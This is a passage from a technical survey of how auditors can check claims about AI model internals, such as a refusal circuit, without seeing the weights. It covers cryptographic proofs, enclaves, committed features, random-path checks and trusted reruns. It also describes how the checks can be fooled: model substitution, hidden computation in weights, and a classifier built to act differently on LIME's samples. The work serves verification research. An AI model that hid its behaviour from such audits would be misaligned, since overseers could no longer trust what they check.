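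Without merging, the auditor downloads 124 GB of proofs. At 17 seconds each, checking them one after another takes about 31 hours. Someone with the weights could rerun all the prompts in about 14 minutes of GPU time, which is the 17 hours divided by FlashProve's average overhead of 72. Checking the proofs in parallel, one per thread, would take less than 31 hours but wouldn't reduce the download. A circuit test with three runs per prompt would increase the download to 373 GB.

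| | Computing time | Data the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer proves the outputs | 17 hours on one GPU | The weights |
| Auditor checks separate proofs | 31 hours on 24 threads, one proof at a time | 124 GB |
| Someone with the weights reruns the prompts | 14 minutes, in GPU time | The weights |
| Auditor checks a merged proof | Target: seconds to a few minutes | Target: one short proof |

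Separate proofs therefore don't make verification time proportional to the explanation, because the auditor's work grows with the number of prompts. Aggregation has to merge them into one proof that takes about as long to check as one of its parts. FlashProve's verifier takes 21 seconds per proof on a single thread, so a merged proof could take several times longer than that to check and still take less than the 14 minutes.

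The developer also has to be able to aggregate the proofs in a reasonable amount of GPU time. Solberg provides some figures for a rough estimate. Sable's verifier makes 4.2 million calls to the inner function of a hash for a 4,096-token proof, and Solberg's system can prove each call in 2.8 microseconds. That adds about 12 seconds, or 13%, to a proof that took 92.5 seconds to make. The real figure will be higher, because the 2.8 microseconds cover only part of the work of proving a hash, and the verifier does other arithmetic too. But even if aggregating the proofs took as long as making them, the audit would need only 34 hours of GPU time instead of 17.

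The final proof can also be short. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models (2025)* describes a system that uses recursion to build constant-size proofs without a trusted setup, and applies it to a version of the DeepSeek language model. The proof of proof by Cong and colleagues is another way to shorten the final proof. The remaining task is to combine either method with a prover as fast as FlashProve, and to do so for thousands of runs.

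The new parts would need a separate security analysis. FlashProve's machine-checked theorem covers only the statements the system proves now, which don't include ablations or comparisons with an explanation. Help Net Security notes that even for the current system, the team won't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match.

### Proving only some of the runs

Until somebody builds the merged version, an auditor could avoid most of the work by sampling the proofs as well as the prompts. The developer would first commit to its claimed error on each of the 6,623 prompts. The auditor would then ask for proofs for only 459 of them, chosen at random.

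This works because one false entry can't change the average much. If every error lies between 0 and 1, lowering the average from 3% to 2% takes at least 67 false entries. A random sample of 459 entries would include at least one of them with 99% probability. The auditor therefore accepts only a claimed average of 2% or less, instead of 3%.

Proving 459 outputs takes 71 minutes on one GPU. The proofs total 8.6 GB, and checking them takes about 2.7 hours on one thread. The auditor's work no longer grows in proportion to the number of prompts, except for reading one claimed number per prompt. In return, the auditor accepts a total risk of about 2% instead of 1%, and an honest developer needs a more accurate explanation to pass.

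The scheme in *Maverick* doesn't need a proof for each run. The server does only ordinary inference, and the client checks the computation as it happens. For the Llama model, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the client stores only 3.3 GB. Most of that is the table that converts tokens into activations, and the rest is mainly precomputed projections of the weights, which appear to serve the same purpose as the random column in Freivalds' check. However, the client still has to follow every run, so its work grows with the size of the sample and the dimensions of the model.

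### Opening only the weights that the explanation names

The developer can tie an explanation to a committed model with much less work by opening only the weights the explanation lists. A Merkle tree with 400 billion leaves has 39 levels, so each opened weight comes with 39 hashes of 32 bytes, or about 1.2 KB. If the explanation lists 10,000 weights, the openings total about 12.5 MB. Checking them takes 390,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in about a second.

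The auditor's work here is proportional to |E| · log N, which is close to the goal. But the openings prove only that the 10,000 weights have the stated values, not that the other weights are irrelevant.

Suppose a tiny model computes 3x₁ + w·x₂, and the explanation is that the output is three times x₁. Opening the first weight confirms the 3. The explanation is right if w is 0 and badly wrong if w is 50, but the auditor sees the same opening in both cases. Hiding the opened weights with a zero-knowledge proof, as Song does, wouldn't help.

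*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that commits to a record of a model's computation and opens it along randomly chosen paths through the network. This cut proving times from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and for Llama-2-7B. Because the developer can't predict the paths, it can't falsify much of the computation without risking detection. But the developer knows in advance which places an explanation names, so opening those places gives no such protection.

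The developer can prove a property of all the remaining weights without opening any of them. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 1,000 activations, each between −1 and 1, and the explanation uses 10 of them. With sumcheck, the developer can prove that the squares of the other 990 weights add up to at most 0.0001. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, those weights can change the output by at most √(0.0001 × 990), or about 0.31, on any input. The auditor's work grows only logarithmically with the number of weights, but the developer has to go through every weight.

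This gives a true worst-case claim for one layer. But the weights outside a real circuit usually aren't that small, and limits of this kind become very large over many layers, as they did in BlockCert.

A large commitment also doesn't mean that the model uses all its weights. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which zeros or specially structured weights hide a small computation inside a nominally large architecture. An explanation of such a model could look impressively short compared with N. The sampled protocol would still test the explanation correctly, because the proofs cover whatever the committed weights compute.

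### Worst-case claims need an argument to compress

A cryptographic proof shows that a computation returned a certain result. The choice of computation is clear for a sampled claim, but for a worst-case claim the developer first has to find a feasible computation whose result covers every input in the domain. Trying every input works for a toy transformer but is infeasible for a language model, and cryptography can't supply a shorter argument if the developer doesn't have one.

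PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private*, uses an existing argument for small regions. The algorithm behind that argument, CROWN, bounds the network's outputs for all inputs within a chosen distance of a given input. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines, then works backwards through the layers to express the bounds in terms of the input.

For example, suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3. The upper line is 0.75(z + 1), which equals the ReLU's output at both ends of the interval. Because a ReLU only bends upwards, the line can't fall below it in between, so checking the two endpoints is enough to prove the upper bound for every z in the interval. The lower line is z, which is never above the ReLU.

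Functions with an S-shaped curve need four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve is parallel to the line. Which conditions matter depends on whether those two places lie inside the interval. Revealing whether they do would leak information about the weights, so PANDA checks a single set of conditions that works in every case. The developer searches outside the proof for good lines, and the proof only confirms that they are valid.

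The table gives results for ReLU networks that recognize digits, all on one processor core. The parameter counts follow from the networks' dimensions.

| Layers × width | Parameters | CROWN, with the weights | Prover's time | Verifier's time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 16,000 | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 0.97 s | 3 MB |
| 3 × 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 × 1,024 | 2.9 million | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |

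For the largest network, checking the proof takes more than 20 times as long as running CROWN with the weights. At this size, the proof benefits the auditor only by providing a guarantee about secret weights.

That could change for wider networks. Between the first two rows, CROWN's time grows about 1,700-fold, while the verifier's grows less than fivefold. But adding a layer roughly doubles both. CROWN makes a separate backward pass for every layer, so going from three layers to four raises the number of steps through activation functions from three to six, which would explain the doubling. In PANDA as it stands, a verifier wouldn't become faster relative to CROWN as networks got deeper.

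The timings come from a version that omits the zero-knowledge parts for simplicity. According to *Certified but Private*, adding them should increase proving time by only a small constant factor. CROWN fails to certify some true claims, so a failure doesn't show that a claim is false. The tests used only cases that CROWN had already certified, and PANDA certified all of them.

PANDA could prove the kind of claim about a circuit that Hadad and colleagues checked, although it wasn't designed for explanations. It can prove an upper limit on any weighted combination of a network's outputs. If a network and a circuit were joined at their input, PANDA would have to prove that M(x) − E(x) and E(x) − M(x) are both at most the tolerance δ throughout the neighbourhood. This looks feasible now for a small, fully connected image classifier.

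*Explaining, Fast and Slow (2025)* further reduces the work for sufficient explanations, which are sets of input features that fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. Before searching for an explanation, it replaces the network with a much smaller abstract one, built so that any explanation sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too crude, the explanation includes more features than necessary, so the method enlarges the network step by step to shorten the explanation.

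A developer could prove once that a small, published abstract network correctly covers the committed model. The auditor could then verify any number of explanations on the abstract network without further help, in time that depends on that network's size instead of N. These checks could still take exponential time in the worst case, and the developer would have to accept that the abstract network reveals something about the weights. This combination is also a derivation.

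### A compact proof inside a cryptographic one

PANDA's guarantees cover small neighbourhoods, while the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues cover a whole domain. Whoever runs their calculation C, which returns a guaranteed accuracy b, needs the weights. An outsider could instead receive a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

There are weights that match the published commitment, and C returns b on them.

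The auditor reads the argument Q that b is never too high, confirms that the proof concerns the same C, and checks the proof. It can then conclude that the committed model's accuracy is at least b on every distribution that Q covers. As before, the auditor doesn't have to judge the explanation, because a wrong one only makes b lower.

The developer can also make C easier to prove by supplying some of its results. One version of the max-of-four proof depends on the strongest pattern in the table of attention scores. Finding that pattern takes a lengthy calculation, but the developer can do it outside the proof. The proof then only has to show that the pattern plus a remainder equals the table, and that the remainder is small. A poorly chosen pattern couldn't produce a false guarantee, because the remainder would be large.

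For the toy transformer, this would save the auditor no time. The longest useful version of C takes about 2²⁵ operations, which any laptop can do in well under a second. As with PANDA, the proof's only benefit would be keeping the weights secret. It would save meaningful time for larger models, where C might take hours.

The amount of arithmetic is probably not the obstacle. The main term in the sub-cubic proof's operation count is v²d, where v is the number of possible tokens and d is the width of the model. For a one-layer transformer with 100,000 possible tokens and a width of 4,096, this is about 4 × 10¹³, roughly as many operations as FlashProve proves for a single request of 1,024 tokens. C uses more comparisons than a language model does, and comparisons take longer to prove than matrix products, but a developer could supply many times the computation needed to prove that request.

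The real obstacle is that nobody has a C that returns a useful b for a deep language model.

C would also need careful rounding, because a proof works with whole numbers and rounding a limit in the wrong direction can make a true guarantee false. PANDA relies on an assumption about rounding that its developers tested by experiment. *Certified but Private* mentions Azkaban, a system developed around the same time, which handles rounding in a provably sound way but produces larger proofs and takes longer to produce them.

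### What remains for each kind of claim

| Claim | Can the auditor's time follow the length of the explanation? | What the developer has to prove | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Yes | A full run of the method, or a certificate that its result is right | An affordable proof of a circuit search |
| Sampled faithfulness | Yes, in principle | The model's runs on the sample and their comparison with the explanation | Ablated runs and aggregation in a fast system |
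| Worst-case | Only if a feasible argument exists | The calculation in that argument | Useful arguments for large language models |

How much the developer must prove for a procedure claim depends largely on whether the method's result is easier to check than to find. Yadav and colleagues could use the duality gap for LIME because LIME's result is the solution to an optimization problem. ACDC has no comparable shortcut. Its circuit depends on every decision to keep or delete an edge, and each decision depends on the earlier ones, so the developer would have to prove the entire search. The auditor's check would still be short. An auditor who cares more about the circuit's quality than about how it was found would do better to ask for a sampled faithfulness claim.

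If a claim concerns the whole model, the work that grows with N shifts to the developer. Song's scheme reduces how much the developer has to prove, because the proving work scales with the blocks of weights that the random samples touch. But the server still has to run the whole model first, and the developer has to commit to every weight.

A developer has to make the commitment only once for each version of its model. A developer that updates its model every week would have to repeat both the commitment and the test every week, because a proof about the old weights doesn't guarantee anything about the new ones.

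The auditor's time also depends on the required security. Sable's verifier opens 153 random positions in the encoded data, and a puzzle makes each attempt at cheating take about 2³⁰ hashes. Together, these give an error of about 2⁻¹⁰³. Each opening contributes roughly half a bit of security, so lowering the error to 2⁻¹²⁸ would take about 50 more openings, whatever the size of the model or the explanation.

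## What can an outsider check without a full cryptographic proof?

An auditor who can accept a weaker guarantee than a cryptographic proof has several options that require less computation. These rely on assumptions instead, such as that a chip maker has kept its keys secret, or that a dishonest developer would cheat only by running a different model. Some can test the refusal explanation itself, while others only give evidence about which model was running.

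### Running the test inside an enclave

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts the enclave's memory. The developer can then load its weights and the auditor can load its test without either seeing the other's data.

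The auditor finds out what the enclave is running through remote attestation:

1. As the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys for communication.
3. The auditor sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, the public communication key and the auditor's number.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. If everything matches, it sends its test, encrypted for the enclave.

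The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report, and the communication key stops it from showing a genuine enclave's report while sending the test to another machine. The hashes are useful only if the auditor knows what software they stand for, so outsiders must be able to rebuild that software from public source code and get identical files. One honest person who rebuilds it and publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

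The enclave's report also has to cover the weights. The enclave can hash them as it loads them and compare the result with the developer's published commitment. This takes on the order of N steps, but the enclave does them, and the time the auditor needs to check the report doesn't depend on the model's size.

The protection has to extend to the chips that run the model. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes building this protection into the AI accelerator or bridging the CPU's enclave to the accelerator.

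### Examining activations without exporting the weights

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has designed a way for auditors to examine a model's internals in an enclave. The design follows Tlaie and Farrell's 2025 argument for deeper access. An auditor can record activations, change them, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model handle each token. Separate controls limit and monitor what leaves the enclave.

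Those controls are necessary because activations can reveal weights. Suppose one step of a model multiplies 4,096 activations by a matrix. An auditor who exported the exact inputs and outputs of that step for 4,096 independent tokens could solve for every weight in the matrix. Exporting only the average error of an explanation would reveal far less.

McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report a test of the design in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, sells the enclave platform that Pour Demain used. The test used eight H200 GPUs to run vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave's protection made the test 33% to 38% slower.

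Most of that overhead comes from how the library, vllm-lens, copies out activations. A GPU takes hundreds of instructions from the CPU to generate one token. The serving program, vLLM, normally records these instructions once and replays them with a single command. But vllm-lens does its copying with small pieces of Python code, which a replay would skip, so it has to turn the recording off. The CPU then sends every instruction separately, and the enclave has to encrypt the traffic between the CPU and the GPU.

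| Configuration | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving, with recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

These times seem to come from a different model, since McCann-Sayles and Verma list GLM-5.1's overheads separately, as 6.7% for ordinary serving and 33.4% with vllm-lens. The percentages leave out the slowdown from turning off the recording. The full set-up takes nearly five times as long as ordinary serving outside an enclave. A version that turned off the recording only for the layers under study could avoid much of this slowdown, but nobody has built it yet.

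Even a fivefold slowdown in an enclave is small compared with the slowdown from a cryptographic proof. Testing the whole circuit on Llama 4 Maverick, with three runs for each of the 6,623 prompts, would take about three and a half hours of GPU time in the enclave, compared with about two days for a proof. An ACDC search over 32,000 edges would take about four years of GPU time, compared with 62 years for a proof, so a hundred GPUs could finish it in the enclave in about two weeks. This makes an enclave the most practical way to check a procedure claim about a circuit search.

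The library would need more work first. According to its announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, it currently handles only the residual stream, the main set of activations passed from layer to layer. That is enough to read or suppress many sparse autoencoder features, but ablating a single attention head or edge would need additional hooks. Model size seems less of an obstacle. In the same announcement, an evaluation took just under two minutes for a model with 27 billion parameters on one machine, and about four and a half minutes for one with a trillion parameters on four machines.

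*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar architecture. It judges the enclave technology ready for production, but says the interface for examining the model still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what developers have put in place.

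### What can go wrong with trusted hardware

The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, which could certify a fake chip or lose control of its certification keys. The lowest layers of a chip's software are closed-source, so outsiders can't rebuild them. A flaw in any layer above can also undo the protection.

Anyone who extracts the secret from one genuine chip can sign reports for software that never ran. The auditor would accept those reports unless it had restricted the audit to particular chips. Trask and colleagues say that users can rely on the enclave's guarantees only if they believe the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to collude. That is harder to assume in an audit, because the developer may have a strong motive to cheat and may own the building that houses the machine.

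Their own pilot, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, left several of these problems open. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark, using an H100 in Google's cloud. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact build of the operating system. The evaluating organisation, AVERI, couldn't inspect all of the model's code and knowingly accepted this.

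The pilot was mainly meant to keep the prompts and the weights secret. To that end, Trask and colleagues propose letting a developer hide parts of its code if the enclave confirms that those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. This would prevent the code from leaking the auditor's prompts, but the code could still compute something other than the model the developer described, so an auditor of explanations would need to see more of the code.

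An enclave also provides evidence only about what ran inside it. To show that customers are using the audited model, the developer would have to serve them from attested machines too, or give other evidence of which model produced each reply.

### Committing to features before the auditor chooses where to look

Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, tries to provide such evidence without special hardware. If the auditor asks for evidence only after receiving a reply, a provider that has swapped in a cheaper model can still produce that evidence with the advertised one.

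Liu's scheme therefore requires the provider to commit first. The provider runs a sparse autoencoder on one published layer and keeps the 32 strongest features, with their values, at each position in the text. It puts these lists in a Merkle tree, along with hashes of the prompt and reply, and sends the top hash with the reply. The verifier then picks random positions, and the provider opens the lists at those positions.

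The verifier compares the opened lists with reference values from 96 test prompts, based on published research about circuits. For each reference, the score is the average over its 32 features of

|f − μ| / σ,

where f is the value in the provider's list, μ is the expected value and σ is the usual variation between honest runs on different software and number formats. The verifier averages these scores and rejects the reply if the result is above a threshold.

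Liu tested the scheme against 17 kinds of attack on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. All the attacks scored above the threshold. The most successful ones used a smaller or related model fine-tuned to imitate the advertised model's features.

| Advertised model | Threshold | Lowest score for an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.509 | 4.19 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.09 | 105.89 | 97 |
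| Gemma-2-9B | 1.09 | 43.70 | 40 |

The scheme adds 18.5% to the provider's running time for single requests, but at most 2.1% in batches of 32. The extra data for each request is 224 bytes, which matches a 32-byte hash plus one list of 32 features at six bytes each. The verifier's work doesn't depend on N, because each list has 32 entries however large the model is.

The error rates are less certain than they look in the table. Liu set each threshold at the highest score among the honest runs, so those runs could not produce false alarms. The attackers also had limited training budgets, and Liu doesn't claim that the scheme would catch a fully retrained substitute. Nobody has tested the scheme on models with 70 billion parameters or more, although those models are the main reason for wanting it.

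Liu also considers a provider that invents its lists without running the advertised model. One list can match only 32 of the 1,472 features that appear in the references for Qwen3-1.7B, and Liu calculates that such a provider would score at least 29 times the threshold. But an honest list also has only 32 features, so honest scores near 1 seem possible only if the verifier compares each list with the reference for its own prompt. A provider that recognised a public test prompt could then copy the published reference. As future work, Liu suggests secret test prompts that change over time, which would make this harder.

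A provider can also pass by running both models, one to write the reply and the other to produce the commitment. On Liu's system this took 97% as long as honest service. A provider would therefore save little money this way, but a developer that wants to hide how its public model behaves might be willing to pay for both.

This statistical test checks which model was running, not whether the features explain anything. Features that meant nothing to a person would work just as well if they responded consistently in one model and differently in others. For a closed model, the auditor would also need the autoencoder and the reference values, which only someone with access to the real model can produce.

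### Checking a random path through the model

Anchuri and colleagues check the provider's record against the committed weights instead of against typical feature values. The provider commits to every activation from a run. The verifier picks a random output neuron, and the provider opens its value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them. The verifier recomputes the neuron's value from these, then picks one of the neurons that feed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

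Checking neurons at random locations would be simpler, but many of those checks would pass even if the provider had used the wrong model, because similar models compute nearly the same values in their early layers. A full path always includes the late layers, where models differ most, and ends at an input the verifier already knows.

On Llama-2-7B, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof on the same machine. Verification took 12 milliseconds instead of 2.36 seconds, but the proof was 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. To check a path, the verifier needs one neuron's incoming weights from each layer, so the work grows with depth times width. If depth and width grow together, a model with a thousand times as many weights takes about a hundred times as much work to check.

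This check takes less computation than a full proof because it replaces full soundness, under which a provider can't get a false output accepted by any method, with what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. Other-model soundness assumes that a dishonest provider runs a different model and commits to the true record of that run. The guarantee holds only if models with sufficiently different outputs also have different activations, and if sampling a few locations is enough to detect the difference.

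Experiments support both conditions, but nobody has proved them for real networks. The sampled paths distinguished Llama-2-7B from its chat version, whose weights are very similar. The team also tried to forge records for the chat model by optimization, but no forgery came close to passing in about 3.5 million path checks.

A provider that cheats is harder to catch if it changes very little. Suppose it falsifies one activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computes everything after it correctly. Only a path through that neuron would expose the change, so each random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching it. Catching it with 99% probability would take about 18,900 paths. If the proofs for those paths shared no data, they would total 64 GB, more than four times the size of the model's weights at 16 bits each.

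An explanation of a refusal may depend on only a few components, so an auditor can't rule out a change to just those components. The openings also reveal weights and activations. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding them with a zero-knowledge proof about the path alone, which they expect to be faster than one about the whole model.

### Settling a dispute between two servers

An auditor can settle any disagreement about a computation with a protocol in which two servers carry it out and at least one is honest. The auditor accepts the result if the servers agree, and otherwise finds the first step at which they differ. The method goes back to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, and some systems built on the Ethereum blockchain use it to check transactions.

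Suppose the computation has eight steps. The auditor asks both servers for a hash of their working data after step 4. The hashes match, so the servers' data must have diverged later, and the auditor asks for the hashes after step 6. Those differ, so it asks for the hashes after step 5, which match. The servers therefore had the same data going into step 6 but got different results. The auditor asks for the few numbers that step 6 uses, checks them against the commitments and repeats that one step to see which server is wrong.

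Each question halves the range, so a computation with S steps takes about log₂ S rounds. A dispute over a 1,024-token run of Llama 4 Maverick, with about 3.3 × 10¹³ operations, would take 45 rounds, and one over an entire ACDC search, with 7.4 × 10²¹ operations, only 73. The servers still have to do the whole computation, but nobody has to produce a cryptographic proof of it.

Two honest servers could also disagree because of rounding, so the developer would need an integer model or strict rules for floating-point operations.

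For a closed model, the harder problem is finding someone to run a second server. That operator needs the weights and must be independent enough that the auditor can rely on them to contradict the developer if the developer's result is false. If the two collude, the auditor sees no disagreement and accepts a false result. A government institute or an embedded evaluator might be suitable, but the auditor could then ask them to do the check alone.

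### Rerunning a sample of the records

A trusted organisation with the weights can repeat the developer's computations. To protect the weights, it could work in an isolated facility, on machines with no outside connection, and release only the agreed results. Each rerun takes compute in proportion to the model's active parameters, but the outside auditor only has to read a signed report.

The facility can rerun a random sample of requests instead of all of them. Before the facility chooses the sample, the developer could commit to a record of every request, with the prompt, the reply and the settings. As with the sampled proofs, if 1% of the records are false, a sample of 459 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are ten thousand records or ten billion. For requests of 1,024 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick, rerunning the sample would take about a minute of GPU time.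 Detecting rarer faults would require a larger sample.

This works only if the developer records every request. Customers could help check this by keeping the commitment they receive with each reply and confirming that the final set of records includes it. Their conversations may be private, which is another reason to keep the records inside the facility.

Reruns also need some tolerance for rounding differences. In Liu's tests, feature values from honest runs on different software typically differed by about 2%, and in one case in twenty they differed by more than 6.5%. A developer could hide small changes within a tolerance that wide. Running the same software on the same type of chip should allow a stricter comparison.

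An enclave can replace the trusted staff. Liu describes AFTUNE, a system that records a model's computation during fine-tuning or use and reruns selected parts inside an enclave, with an overhead of 14% to 83%.

Unlike any automated scheme, people with the weights can follow up on a surprising result when checking a claim about an explanation. If the refusal circuit fails on a disguised request, they can try another ablation the same afternoon. With a proof or an attested program, the auditor and developer would first have to agree on a new computation.

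| Route | What the auditor has to trust | What the check covers | How cost grows with N | Claims about explanations it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | The chip maker and the attested software | Any agreed program, run on the committed weights | Auditor: no growth. Enclave: like an ordinary run, plus overhead | Procedure and sampled faithfulness; worst-case if a feasible calculation exists |
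| Committed features | That the provider isn't running a second model and the tested attacks are representative | Whether the features look like the advertised model's | Auditor: no growth. Provider: a small addition to each run | None directly; evidence about which model was running |
| Random paths | That a cheat would run a noticeably different model | Sampled neurons, against the committed weights | Auditor: depth × width for each path. Provider: one run and a commitment | None directly; evidence about which model was running |
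| Two servers | That at least one is honest | The first step on which they disagree | Auditor: logarithmic. Servers: the full computation, twice | Procedure and sampled faithfulness; worst-case if a feasible calculation exists |
| Trusted rerun | The organisation and its facility | A random sample of records, or any agreed test | Auditor: no growth. Facility: in proportion to active parameters | Procedure and sampled faithfulness; worst-case if a feasible calculation exists |

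## Does a valid proof make an explanation true?

A cryptographic proof, an enclave's report or a trusted rerun can establish that a computation on the committed model gave a certain result, but not that the result is a good account of how the model works. A developer that can't forge a proof can still mislead an auditor by proving a true statement that reveals less about the model than it appears to.

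### A correct explanation of a deceptive model

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a model can recognise the invented people in LIME's samples and treat them differently from real ones. They started with a classifier f that labelled defendants in COMPAS, a US criminal-justice dataset, as high-risk exactly when they were African American. They then made an innocent classifier ψ, which used only an artificial feature unrelated to race, and combined the two:

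e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

To tell real data from invented data, Slack and colleagues made noisy copies of the real records and trained a random forest of 100 decision trees to separate the copies from the originals. Most of LIME's samples look like noisy copies, so LIME mostly explains ψ. They report that LIME's explanations didn't flag race as important for any test case, even though the combined model judged real defendants by race. They got similar results with SHAP and on two other datasets.

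*ExpProof* would accept such an explanation, and Yadav and colleagues say that preventing this attack requires a proof of training. Their protocol makes the architecture public, which would expose an obvious switch between two classifiers, but a bank could probably train one ordinary-looking network to behave the same way. A proof of training would then help only if the auditor also examined the data and the training objective, because the bank could give a valid proof for a model it had trained to deceive LIME.

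A better defence is to test the explanation on real people. Suppose the explanation is that the artificial feature determines the model's decisions, and this feature is in effect a coin flip. The explanation will then correctly predict only half of the model's decisions about real defendants, so a sampled faithfulness claim about them would fail badly. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and found that a quality measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation above the innocent-looking ones. However, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work showing that nobody can completely eliminate "fairwashing", the use of explanations to make a model seem fairer than it is.

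### Choosing among explanations that fit

Even if a model wasn't built to mislead, several explanations of it can pass the same test, and the developer can pick the most flattering one. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have been enough, both explanations are true, and a bank that fears a discrimination claim will mention the income rather than the postcode.

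Circuits give a developer even more choice. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale varied seven choices in the search for a circuit, including the type of ablation and the measure of success, using only settings from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations tested, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

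If p_c is the share of combinations that lead to statement c, two combinations drawn at random disagree with a probability of about

1 − Σ p_c².

This came to 73.2%. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) attributed it to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

Some of this disagreement was about the size of the circuit. When Mahale held the size fixed and left it out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about which layers mattered, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits contain real information, but not enough to ensure that two competent analysts reach the same conclusion. Mahale proposes accepting a circuit as evidence only if a large share of defensible settings lead to the same statement, at least 80% on the loosest standard. The study covers one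 model and one task, so the figures may differ for larger models.

Other work also finds that circuits are often not unique. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search in which Méloux and colleagues found many valid explanations for small networks trained on logical functions, and more as the networks grew. The paper's own experiments suggest that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This is mildly encouraging for the bleach prompt, which Claude probably refuses with confidence. But in the same study, two types of ablation gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

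To defend itself against the charge of picking a convenient circuit, a developer can commit to the method and settings before it runs the search. It can also prove the results for a range of settings that the auditor chooses, although each additional search increases the proving time.

### Are the features real?

Explanations that use SAE features also depend on how the developer trained the autoencoder. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. It also cites evidence that features from untrained, random models score about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained models. A feature with a convincing label may therefore reveal little about what the model has learned.

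In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) look for something inside a model that doesn't depend on the analyst's choices. They treat the layers as successive moments in time and fit a linear map that predicts certain functions of the activations at one layer from their values at the layer before. Under their assumptions, the map's eigenvalues (the factors by which it scales particular directions) are the same whatever coordinates the analyst uses, and the error in estimating them from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

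One of the theorem's assumptions is that the functions at each layer depend only on the same functions at the layer before and on a linear effect of the attention output. Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this, so the theorem doesn't cover SAEs, but this doesn't prove that SAE features can't be unique. The quantities that the theorem does cover also make poor explanations. On the sentence-completion task that Mahale used, deleting eight of the corresponding directions removed 25% of the model's preference for the right name, while deleting the eight directions in which the activations vary most removed 60%.

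An auditor may not need unique features if the model demonstrably depends on the ones in the explanation. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with features that respond to a single word, because it is clear what deleting them should do. They deleted a feature with value f and decoder direction w by replacing the activation a with a − f·w, then measured how the model's score for that word changed. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, deleting these features lowered the score significantly more than deleting comparable features.

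The effect depended on the autoencoder, though. On Gemma-3-1B, it was significant in 9 of 26 layers with one family of autoencoders and in 18 of 25 with another. With the first family, the word kept roughly its original rank after 91% of deletions, which suggests that other features made up for the missing one. With the second, this happened after 68%. An ablation result for one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence about an explanation that uses another, and the developer should prove the ablation for the features named in the explanation.

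### What a formal guarantee covers

Anthropic's refusal circuit relies on a replacement model that imitates parts of Claude, so its value depends on how close the imitation is. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on the error of two kinds of replacement, one of them the sparse autoencoder. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model on a set H of activations if

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for all h in H.

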